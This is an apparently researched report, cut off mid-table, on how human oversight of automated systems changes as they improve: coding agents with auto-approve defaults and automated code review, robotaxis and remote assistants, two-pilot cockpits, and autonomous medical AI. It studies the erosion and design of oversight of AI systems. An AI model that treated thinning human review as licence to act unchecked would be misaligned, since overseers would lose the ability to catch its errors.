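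Their data come from a single period, April to November 2025, so they cannot show which of these explanations is right. Surveying the same systems again after their owners installed better models could show whether the limits loosened. The researchers also found their sample largely through their professional networks and events for agent developers, so the percentages are not reliable estimates for agents in general.

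*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 well-known products, found much more autonomy. It classifies the agents on Feng and colleagues' five levels, using public information as of 31 December 2025.

| Type of agent | Level of autonomy |
|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 1 to 3 |
| Web browsers | 4 to 5 |
| Business agents, while a customer sets them up | 1 to 2 |
| Business agents, once deployed | 3 to 5 |

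A business customer might configure an agent step by step, then leave it to run whenever an email arrives. Someone who saw only the configuration would conclude that a person was in charge throughout.

The two surveys differ partly because they used different selection criteria. The index includes only products that can operate with minimal human oversight, so their high autonomy partly reflects that requirement, while Pan and colleagues included any agent in production or a pilot. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, most of the 30 products rely on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Products built on similar models can therefore have quite different levels of autonomy, which suggests that the kind of product strongly influences autonomy.

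The index also found little public evidence that developers had tested highly autonomous agents more thoroughly. Developers had published a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents with the most autonomy. They may have tested the other nine without publishing the results.

### Does the checking move to code review?

If a programmer stops approving an agent's commands but carefully reads the finished code, human oversight has moved to a later stage. Software teams usually review finished code through *pull requests*, proposed changes that colleagues can read before someone merges them into the main program. Records of pull requests show whether people do more checking at this stage.

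*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5-fold.

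The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with at least one reviewer comment fell from 39% to 21%. The approximate numbers below combine these percentages with the growth in volume, with the original total set at 100.

| Human review | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Review without a comment | 50 | 146 |
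| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew ninefold. The share of pull requests with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Much of the review of finished code at this company was also being automated, so human checking did not simply move from commands to finished code. OpenAI similarly reports that an automated reviewer checks all of its internal pull requests.

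A shortage of reviewers seems to explain the fall better than greater trust in AI-written code does. This fits the argument that human checks become a bottleneck as agents speed up. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as the others. The AI-labelled requests also drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging. The company kept pace largely by sending fewer changes through thorough human review, not by reviewing each one faster.

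The share of pull requests that undid earlier work, known as reverts, did not rise. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but reverts would not reveal undiscovered bugs or code that will be hard to maintain. They also became a less sensitive warning sign as the number of new pull requests grew.

Public projects on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, show a different trend. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that in mid-2025 more than half of the agent-written pull requests that projects merged had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen close to the share for human-written pull requests, about 14%. Coding models improved during those months, so by this measure human oversight increased along with capability.

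That result depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had told the agent to write it. Agent-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author. Agarwal and colleagues consider both choices defensible.

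They also cite research by Yu and colleagues, who found that individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both trends could be real, since more projects might require someone to look at agent-written code while each person looks less closely. Counting reviewed pull requests would show only the first change.

Human review also varies by agent. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared 37,623 pull requests from five coding agents between December 2024 and July 2025. Those from GitHub Copilot drew the most human reviews and requests for changes, while those from Claude Code waited longest for a first human review, a median of 12.6 hours. Projects reverted Codex's changes about half as often as changes written by people. The agents worked in different projects on different tasks, so these differences do not show that people check weaker agents more.

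AI also changes what human review involves. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 GitHub projects, divided into three groups by how quickly AI reviewers came into use. After AI agents began reviewing, they took part in an average of 36%, 76% or 93% of pull requests, depending on the group.

When an agent started a review, or several agents took part, the agents usually inspected the code and a person added one short comment. In one example, an agent summarised a bug fix and the human reviewer replied, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me." The project then merged the fix. A count of human reviews would include this one, although the reviewer had not confirmed that the bug existed.

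Two of the three groups reached decisions faster once agents were reviewing, but Zhong and colleagues found no improvement in review quality, which they measured by warning signs in the review process rather than by counting bugs. The sign that increased most was one reviewer handling at least half of an author's pull requests, which is almost bound to happen when a project assigns the same AI tool to everything. The result is weak evidence that more faulty code got through.

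They also cite a figure from Google, where AI now generates 75% of new code. That figure does not measure how much of the code people check, which can vary widely, as the company and GitHub studies show.

### A better model, a more experienced user or a new default?

Human oversight of a coding agent can fall because the model has improved, because its user has gained experience or because the product's default has changed. In most of the records, at least two of these changes happened together.

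The effect of settings is the easiest to see. In OpenAI's example, replacing the human reviewer would cut interruptions from 720 to three without changing the model doing the work. Vorwerck reports that Claude Code now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under its previous default, though people who use auto mode may also give it longer tasks. Anthropic could estimate the effect of the default more precisely by comparing the same users just before and after 14 August, if they kept using the same model. Users who had chosen their own setting could serve as a comparison group.

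Default settings can also make experience seem to matter more than it does. Claude Code used to start everyone on manual approval, so people who had always wanted to give it more autonomy had to find the setting and change it. Part of the rise in full auto-approve from 20% to over 40% may reflect these people changing the setting rather than growing trust, a possibility Anthropic itself mentions.

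Evidence for the effect of a better model is the weakest. He and colleagues checked whether developers who used AI produced more pull requests, relative to those who didn't, after the releases of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and found no clear extra gain after any of them. But the test measured output rather than oversight, and only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release. The company's records also didn't show which model each person used. He and colleagues doubt that even those records would be enough to isolate a new model's effect, because people adopted each model gradually while their use of AI was growing anyway.

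The causes are also linked. Anthropic and OpenAI could hand approvals to an automated reviewer only once they had models good enough to do it, and both said that users were already bypassing manual checks. A better model can therefore lead a company to change its default, which reduces oversight even by people who haven't noticed the improvement.

Isolating the direct effect of a better model on oversight would take a randomised experiment. Researchers could recruit programmers with similar experience and give half of them an older model and half a newer one, without telling them which. Everyone would have the same interface, default settings and tasks. The researchers would plant the same few errors in both agents' work, so that one model's mistakes being easier to spot could not explain a difference in catch rates. They would record how many actions people checked, how long they spent on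 each and how many planted errors they caught. The experiment would need to last weeks, because people take time to learn how far they can trust a system.

Adding two groups, one for each model, with an automated reviewer as the default would show how much of the change came from the setting and whether the setting mattered more with the better model. Another version could let participants choose their own tasks, to include the effect of people giving a better model harder work, which the fixed-task version excludes by design.

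A company could run a simpler version by releasing a new model to a random half of its users a few weeks early. It could then compare approvals and interruptions between the two groups, among users with the same number of past sessions. This would show whether the new model changed how people supervised their agents, but without planted errors it would not show whether they missed more mistakes.

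## Driving and aviation

A programmer can undo most of a coding agent's mistakes, but a mistake by a car or an airliner can kill people within seconds. Engineers have been automating both for decades. Waymo, a sister company of Google, now carries passengers in thousands of cars with nobody at the wheel. Airliners have been able to land themselves since the 1960s, but they still fly with two pilots.

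### Cars that still need a driver

The driving automation most people can buy is Level 2, which means the driver must still watch the road. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is Level 2 even though it can handle most of a journey across a city.

Regulators have responded to driver-assistance systems by demanding closer monitoring of drivers. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States after the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, concluded that the company's Autopilot system did too little to prevent misuse. Tesla sent the cars a software update with more warnings and attention checks. Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, because crashes had continued.

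Google ran into the same problem in 2013, when it lent employees cars that drove themselves on freeways but needed a person ready to take over. John Krafcik, later Waymo's chief executive, told reporters that the company had filmed them napping, putting on make-up and using their phones at up to 56 mph. Because people monitored the car badly, Google stopped working on systems that hand control back to a driver and set out to build a car that would not need one. It made this decision well before the car could drive safely alone.

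### Asking the driver to take over

Level 3 systems allow the driver to stop watching the road but still require them to take over on request. Under UN Regulation 157, the main international rule for such systems, the driver normally has at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the rule allows, a car covers about 360 metres in that time. It must drive safely over that distance and then stop safely if the driver doesn't respond. The manufacturer therefore has to build much of what a Level 4 car needs, even though the driver must still stay awake to take over.

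The manufacturer may also take on more liability. Mercedes-Benz said it would accept responsibility for crashes that its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, caused while in control. But in the US, the system worked only on certain freeways at up to 40 mph, so it was mostly useful in traffic jams.

Several carmakers have given up on Level 3 or sold very little of it. Audi announced a Level 3 system in 2017 and abandoned it in 2020. Honda leased 100 Level 3 cars in Japan in 2021. Mercedes-Benz launched Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022, but the newspaper Handelsblatt reported in January 2026 that the company would leave it out of the revised S-Class because of low demand and high costs. Mercedes-Benz switched to a Level 2 system that works in more places. A California State Assembly analysis lists only one company with a permit to deploy a Level 3 vehicle in the state. General Motors has nevertheless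 announced a system for 2028 that will let drivers take their eyes off the road.

Carmakers have used much of the improvement in technology to make Level 2 systems more capable while leaving the driver in charge, so cars have not moved steadily up the automation scale.

### Taking the safety driver out

Developers usually begin testing a driverless car with a *safety driver*, an employee who sits at the wheel and takes over when necessary. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road at night. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious accidents, found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. It resumed testing on public roads that December with two people in each car.

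Waymo started driving without safety drivers near Phoenix in 2017. Arizona required no special permit, so the company largely decided for itself when its cars were ready. It opened its driverless service to the public there in 2020.

California required companies to get permission for each step in deploying driverless cars. Waymo received the state's first permit for fully driverless testing in 2018, and Hawkins (2018) reported that it would limit the cars to five communities it knew well, including the one around its headquarters. The Department of Motor Vehicles licenses the cars, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may carry paying passengers. In August 2023 the CPUC let Waymo and Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. City officials had objected that the cars were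 getting in the way of emergency crews. When Waymo applied in January 2026 to expand its service, the CPUC took until mid-August to approve it (CPUC, 2026).

Under California DMV rules from April 2026, a company must test its vehicles with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to deploy them. Fredly (2026) reports in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* that each stage requires 50,000 miles of testing for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones.

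These distances are too short to prove that a car drives more safely than a human. Even 50,000 miles without a crash would show, with 95% confidence, only that the crash rate was below about one per 17,000 miles. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every road death. Most of the evidence about safety therefore has to come from driving without a safety driver.

Waymo now has a lot of that evidence. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) gives the company's figures for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. According to those figures, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. Outsiders have found similar patterns in earlier data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety removed duplicates and irrelevant incidents from companies' crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and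 reached the conclusion in its article's title, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes and concluded that Waymo probably could not have prevented most of them.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's record is hard to interpret because the company keeps changing its cars and software. Deaths are also too rare for firm conclusions. At the national average rate, human drivers would have had only three or four fatalities over the same distance.

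Tesla has moved more slowly. It launched a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat. It began offering some rides without an employee in January 2026, but most of the service's cars still carried one that spring. Its San Francisco Bay Area service started with a person at the wheel. In October, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) described Tesla as not close to Waymo's scale.

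### One assistant for 43 cars

Driverless vehicles still get human help from remote staff. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote assistance. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, explains that staff can advise Aurora's driverless trucks about situations such as an unusual road closure but cannot drive them. If nobody answers a truck's request, it should make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Tesla lets its staff steer a stuck car themselves as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph.

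Waymo reported in its reply to Markey that about 70 remote assistants are on duty at any time. Half of its assistants are in the United States and half are in the Philippines. They respond to requests that the driving software sends when a situation is ambiguous, rather than watching the cars. An assistant might check whether a passenger has left the car or suggest a path around an obstacle. The software can reject the suggestion, and it usually resolves the question before anyone answers.

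Waymo had just over 3,000 cars at the time, or about 43 for each assistant on duty. But many of those cars would have been parked or charging. The fleet drove more than four million miles a week, so if its average speed was 20 mph, about 1,190 cars were moving at a typical moment, or 17 per assistant.

| Service | People counted | Vehicles per person |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary taxi | Driver at work | 1 |
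| Robotaxis under an earlier Chinese rule | Remote safety operators | About 3 |
| Waymo, February 2026 | Remote assistants on duty | 43 |
| Waymo, counting only moving cars (estimate) | Remote assistants on duty | 17 |
| Cruise, 2023 | All operations staff | 0.67 |

The Chinese figure comes from Human Progress, which notes that regulators have since loosened the rule. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Cruise employed 1.5 operations workers for every driverless vehicle.

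Waymo's ratio would also be less impressive if it included everyone who keeps the service running. Filling 70 posts around the clock takes nearly 300 people working 40 hours a week. Other staff talk to passengers, retrieve stuck cars, and clean and charge the fleet. Most of this work is not oversight, but some of it used to be part of a taxi driver's job.

Waymo's fleet has grown since February, to 4,488 cars in November according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). If Waymo had hired no more assistants, each would have had 64 cars. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the company wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. At February's ratio of cars to assistants, it would then need about 465 assistants on duty.

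### How often the cars need help

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, criticizes all seven companies for refusing to tell him how often their remote staff intervene. Waymo called its figures a trade secret but said that requests per mile had fallen substantially over time.

Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 161,824 Waymo stops with remote assistance in California between July and September 2026. That is 4.9 per 1,000 miles, the same rate as in the previous quarter. The count probably leaves out many brief requests, because the CPUC requires reporting only for stoppages of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help.

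Because Waymo's cars drove 18% further than in the previous quarter, the number of stops rose by about 18%. People gave more help in total, even though each assistant may have been responsible for more cars. Two quarters are too short to test Waymo's claim of a long-term decline.

An average rate also does not show the days when many cars need help at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. From about 5 p.m. requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and some cars waited at junctions and blocked traffic. The company suspended the service just before 6 p.m. In a filing to the CPUC, Waymo (2026) counted 829 cars in the affected area and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more over 11 hours, though not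 all the stops were at dark signals. SFMTA, the city's transport agency, described three cases in which the cars directly affected the fire department's response.

To prepare for the next power cut, Waymo announced an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to tell cars that an area has lost power, so that they ask for fewer confirmations. It could have hired more assistants instead. Companies responded similarly to the bottleneck in code review, reducing the need for people once there were too few to keep up.

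Remote staff can introduce errors too. Markey's office cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with the bus's stop sign extended, after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. The software can reject unsafe advice, but that did not prevent the violation.

### Permission withdrawn

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over with her trapped underneath. Three weeks later, California's DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and service and accused the company of withholding information about the dragging. Cruise disputed the accusation at the time. It stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars. General Motors ended its funding for the robotaxi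 business in December 2024.

Waymo lost a smaller part of its autonomy in November 2026. It had started taking passengers on freeways a year earlier, but its cars repeatedly drove into closed construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, from June, describes six such events in Phoenix in April, in which the cars failed to recognise signs closing the ramps. Waymo paused freeway rides in May, changed its software and began bringing the rides back in late July. Three cars entered a closure near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on 5 November, and another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic.

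The DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets. It kept testing on freeways, with specialists back at the wheel as safety drivers. The cars continued to carry passengers on ordinary streets.

Nobody was hurt in these incidents. Waymo could cite its crash record, but that record covers all kinds of road, and most of the miles probably came from city streets, so it provides little evidence of how the cars perform in freeway construction zones. The regulator judged the cars' reliability in those conditions, which supports the technical version of the coupling claim.

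The incidents also show a weakness of remote assistance. A car that does not recognise a closed ramp will not request help with it, and Waymo's assistants do not watch for trouble, whereas a safety driver might have seen the signs.

Much of the remaining oversight now covers the whole fleet. Rivers reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 cars twice on the same day in November, once over closed freeway lanes and once because cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo had already fixed the hand-signal fault with a software update, and it kept the cars off freeways as an interim remedy for the other. That one decision changed what every car could do, more quickly than individual drivers could have.

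California has added other checks. CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies to report incidents and stoppages in more detail. Since July 2026, manufacturers have had to keep an emergency telephone line open for officials and give each driverless car a two-way voice link to a remote operator, according to the California Legislature. Sierra Daily News reports that local emergency officials can now order driverless cars out of an area.

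Driving therefore supports the behavioural version for the supervision of individual trips, which fell from one person per car to a small fraction of that. But regulators added reporting duties as the fleets grew and twice withdrew permission, so the evidence does not support the broader idea that oversight disappears.

### From five people in the cockpit to two

In the 1940s, a long-distance airliner might have five people on the flight deck. Airlines cut three of those positions over about 40 years as machines took over the work.

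| Crew member | Main job | What made the job unnecessary | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio operator | Sending and receiving messages, often in Morse code | Voice radio that pilots could use themselves | Mostly by the 1950s |
| Navigator | Working out the aircraft's position | Doppler and inertial navigation | 1960s and 1970s |
| Flight engineer | Managing engines, fuel and electrical systems | Automated monitoring and electronic displays | Mainly the 1980s |

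The last change caused a long dispute. Until 1965, American rules required a flight engineer on large airliners above a certain weight. The regulator then began judging each design by its crew's workload, which allowed smaller jets such as the DC-9 to fly with two pilots. Pilots' unions wanted a third crew member on the Boeing 737, and some airlines carried one for years. In 1981 a task force appointed by President Reagan concluded that new airliners designed for two pilots would be no safer with three. Earlier Boeing 747s had needed a crew of three, but the 747-400, which entered service in 1989, needed only two.

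Aircraft could land automatically before most of these cuts. A British European Airways Trident made the first automatic touchdown on a passenger flight in June 1965. Airlines mainly wanted the technology for fog, when pilots cannot see the runway in time to land by hand. It needs suitable ground equipment and works only within wind limits. Pilots still make most landings by hand. When they use automatic landing, they set it up, monitor the approach and abandon the landing if something goes wrong. Airlines need special approval and trained crews to use it in very low visibility, so this automation added requirements for the people supervising it.

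Keeping two pilots does not guarantee that they pay full attention. Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, summarises a simulator study in which 18 airline pilots reported how often their minds had wandered from the flight. They had unrelated thoughts 21% of the time when everything went to plan and 7% when it did not. In another study, 16 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator had kept their ability to scan instruments and fly by hand, but did worse at navigating without the flight computer and at recognising failures without the automation's help.

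Air France Flight 447 shows how dangerous a sudden return to manual flying can be. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots put the aircraft into a stall and did not recover, and all 228 people on board died. Two pilots were at the controls for the first minute, and the captain joined them soon afterwards. The number of people in a cockpit is therefore a poor measure of how well they can oversee its automation. The number of approvals is a similarly poor measure of how well people can oversee coding agents.

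### What keeps the second pilot

Manufacturers have proposed *extended minimum-crew operations*, in which one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other rested, and both would be at the controls for take-off and landing. Long flights now carry three or four pilots so that two can always be on duty, and the proposal would let airlines carry fewer. Airbus worked on the idea for its A350 and Dassault for its Falcon 10X business jet. Both said regulators would first have to accept it as safe.

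The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study from a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. The final report, published in June 2025, concluded that nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that flying with one pilot on duty in current cockpits was as safe as flying with two. The unresolved problems included a lone pilot falling asleep or becoming ill, the loss of a colleague who checks for mistakes, and the grogginess of a pilot who has just woken up. EASA turned to technology that could make two-pilot cockpits safer.

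Pilots' unions, including the European Cockpit Association and the American Air Line Pilots Association, oppose any reduction in cockpit crew. They argue that the second pilot is an essential safeguard and that the main motive for removing that pilot is to save money. Their members' jobs are also at stake, but the EASA study supports their main safety argument, at least for existing aircraft.

A rule of thumb from aviation medicine shows why rare events matter so much. Doctors have traditionally accepted pilots with up to a 1% risk of sudden incapacitation per year, or about one in a million per hour. Suppose that a tenth of flying time is critical, and that in those moments the other pilot would fail to take over in one case out of 100. The risk of a crash is then

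10⁻⁶ × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

One in a billion per hour is also the usual target for catastrophic equipment failures in airliners. If a lone pilot's incapacitation always led to a crash, the risk would be one in a million per hour, a thousand times higher. An automatic system could bring it back to one in a billion only by landing the aircraft safely 999 times out of 1,000, including in bad weather and at unfamiliar airports. This calculation assumes a worse case than the manufacturers propose, since they would keep a second pilot on board, but somebody or something would still have to notice the incapacitation and wake that pilot.

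In February 2024, the captain of a Lufthansa flight from Frankfurt to Seville left the cockpit, and the co-pilot then lost consciousness. The autopilot kept the aircraft flying steadily for about ten minutes until the captain returned and diverted to Madrid. The automation was good enough to prevent an immediate accident, but the flight still needed a second pilot.

Automation has gone further in small aircraft than in airliners. In 2020 the American regulator approved Garmin's Autoland, which can choose an airport, radio controllers and land if the pilot cannot. It serves mainly as a backup on aircraft that may legally fly with one pilot. Airliners carry far more people, so regulators demand stronger evidence of safety.

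Equipment failures can also create more work than one person can handle. When an engine on a Qantas A380 exploded in 2010, it damaged so many systems that the five pilots who happened to be in the cockpit spent about 50 minutes working through the warnings before they began their approach.

American and European rules currently require at least two pilots on airliners. But regulators have changed crew rules before when they accepted the evidence, so the rules alone do not explain why the two-pilot minimum has lasted. Union resistance does not explain it either, since it delayed the removal of flight engineers but did not prevent it. Unions are also resisting driverless trucks. The Teamsters, the American transport union, are suing to overturn California's rules for testing these trucks, arguing that the state approved the rules without properly studying the dangers (Teamsters, 2026).

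Passengers' trust probably matters too. In a 2017 survey by the bank UBS, 54% of people said they would be unlikely to take a flight without a pilot, and 17% said they would be likely to. The survey asked about removing both pilots, so it is weaker evidence about flights with one pilot.

Airlines also save less per passenger than taxi companies do by removing a person. In an invented example, removing a second pilot who costs $200 an hour from an aircraft with 150 passengers saves about $1.33 per passenger per hour. Removing a taxi driver who costs $20 an hour and carries one passenger at a time saves the full $20. Competition might therefore lead taxi companies to remove drivers before airlines remove second pilots.

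Aviation supports the technical version of the coupling claim, because removing the second pilot safely would require reliability in rare emergencies, which routine automatic flight does not demonstrate. The evidence for the behavioural version is mixed: crews shrank as machines took over specific jobs, but the minimum has stayed at two since the 1980s, while aircraft have become much more capable. A single improvement could still lead to smaller crews if it handled the emergencies for which airlines keep the second pilot.

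## Medicine and weapons

Some systems in medicine and war have acted for years without a person approving each decision. The United States has let software diagnose an eye disease without a doctor since 2018, and its navy has had guns that can pick a target and fire by themselves since 1980. Each of these systems does one small job, while the much more general AI systems that doctors and soldiers now use mostly give advice.

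### An eye test without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels in the retina. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness without timely treatment. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to detect it in ordinary clinics. A staff member photographs the patient's eyes, and the software assesses the images. According to the American College of Physicians' *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018), the result is either more than mild retinopathy, with a referral to an eye specialist, or negative, with advice to repeat the test in 12 months. No doctor looks at the photographs first. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* describes the diagnosis as made "solely by the system without human oversight".

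The FDA based its decision on a trial of 900 diabetic patients with no history of diabetic retinopathy, reported in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. The researchers compared the software's results with those of experts at a specialist centre in Wisconsin, who graded more detailed images of the same patients' eyes.

| Measure | Result | Target set in advance |
|---|---|---|
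| Sensitivity: share of people with the disease whom the software detected | 87.2% | 85% |
| Specificity: share of people without it whom the software cleared | 90.7% | 82.5% |
| Share of people whose photographs the software could use | 96.1% | Not stated |

The uncertainty range for sensitivity was 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be slightly below the target. In the trial, just under 24% of patients had the disease. Among 1,000 similar patients, the software would correctly refer about 208, refer another 71 unnecessarily and miss 30. A specialist would then examine the 279 it referred, but no one would check the 721 it cleared, of whom about 4% would have the disease. Most of those 30 people would be tested again a year later.

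The test is only for people without symptoms or earlier eye problems. Review of Optometry's *Artificial Intelligence Takes on Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018) lists patients who should not have it, including pregnant patients with diabetes and anyone with blurred vision, floaters or previous laser treatment. The test also doesn't look for other eye diseases, such as glaucoma, which a specialist might notice.

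The manufacturer contractually accepts liability for the test's mistakes in place of the clinicians. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls this arrangement "innovative but exceptional". Without it, doctors would have to answer for diagnoses they had no part in, and clinics would have less reason to buy the test.

For many patients, the software did not replace a human check. When the FDA authorised it, the agency said that about half of Americans with diabetes did not see an eye doctor every year (quoted in University of Iowa Research Park, 2018). When one of these patients takes the test, people do a smaller share of all eye examinations, but nobody loses an examination they would otherwise have had.

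Other companies have since developed similar tests for the same disease. The FDA cleared one, EyeArt, in 2020. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of another, AEYE-DS, with more than 1,200 patients.

### General models that advise doctors

A language model can discuss almost any disease, but clinics generally use such models to advise a doctor who makes the decision. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, a Kenyan company, reported on a trial of an assistant built on GPT-4o, which covered nearly 40,000 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. The assistant read clinicians' notes in the background and showed a green, yellow or red light. Clinicians had to look at red warnings but could still reject the advice. Those with the assistant made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment than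 those without it.

A doctor's involvement does not always improve on the model's answer. In a 2024 experiment published in *JAMA Network Open*, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. The median score was 76% for doctors who could consult GPT-4 and 74% for those who could not. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. This resembles the old finding that clinicians who could overrule a statistical formula often did worse than the formula. But the written cases already contained the relevant facts, whereas in practice a doctor has to find them by questioning and examining the patient.

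The eye test was easier to authorise because it answers a single question, and experts could grade every answer. A trial of 900 patients spread evenly over 100 diseases would have only nine patients for each, too few to measure the error rate for each disease. A general model could do well on average and still be dangerous for patients with one disease.

American law also gives developers a reason to build software that advises clinicians rather than deciding for them. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that makes recommendations to clinicians does not count as a medical device if they can independently review the basis for those recommendations. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for this exemption. A company can therefore sometimes avoid FDA review by leaving the decision to a doctor, whether or not its product could make the decision well.

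### Replacing the second reader

In breast-cancer screening, AI can take over part of a human check. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard method or to one supported by AI. According to Lund University, the AI scored each mammogram for risk from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

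The AI-supported method reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). If a share *h* of scans goes to two readers and the rest to one, the number of readings falls by

1 − (1 + h)/2 = (1 − h)/2.

A radiologist still read every scan, so the human review rate stayed at 100% and the number of readings could fall by at most 50%. The 44% reduction implies that about 12% of scans still had two readers, while the rest lost their second reader.

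An earlier analysis found that the AI-supported method detected 29% more cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), published in the *Lancet* in January, reports the latest results, which also cover interval cancers. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Some were visible on the earlier scan and others grew later.

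| Measure | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports the first line as a 12% reduction. With about 53,000 women in each group, that is roughly 82 cancers against 93, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of 11. Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to test whether AI-supported screening was no worse than the standard method, and the results support that. The gain in sensitivity is stronger evidence of an improvement, since a difference that large would be unlikely by chance.

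The trial does not show whether AI could safely read mammograms alone. The AI both sorted the scans and helped radiologists find cancers, and the results do not separate the two effects. Radiologists may also look less carefully at a scan they know has a low score, although any such effect was too small to make the AI-supported group perform worse overall.

Some hospitals can already stop having a person read normal chest X-rays. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit received European certification for ChestLink, which reports on an X-ray by itself if it finds nothing abnormal and leaves the rest to radiologists. Oxipit's plan for introducing the software starts with an audit of the hospital's past X-rays, followed by a period in which radiologists check its reports. As with the eye test, people examine the cases the software flags, and the main danger is that it clears an abnormal one.

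### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

In January 2026 Utah approved a trial in which an AI system made by Doctronic can renew prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes it as the first state-approved programme of its kind. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) says the system covers 192 drugs for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It cannot start a patient on a new drug, so a person has already made the original decision to prescribe.

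The system looks for warning signs, such as a change in the patient's health or a drug that might interact with the prescription. It passes any problem to a clinician and otherwise sends the renewal to a pharmacy. Drug Topics (2026) reports that pharmacists must be told when a renewal came from an automated system.

Doctors check less as the 12-month trial goes on. Healthesystems describes three phases, and Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* gives the approximate sampling rate for the last phase.

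| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
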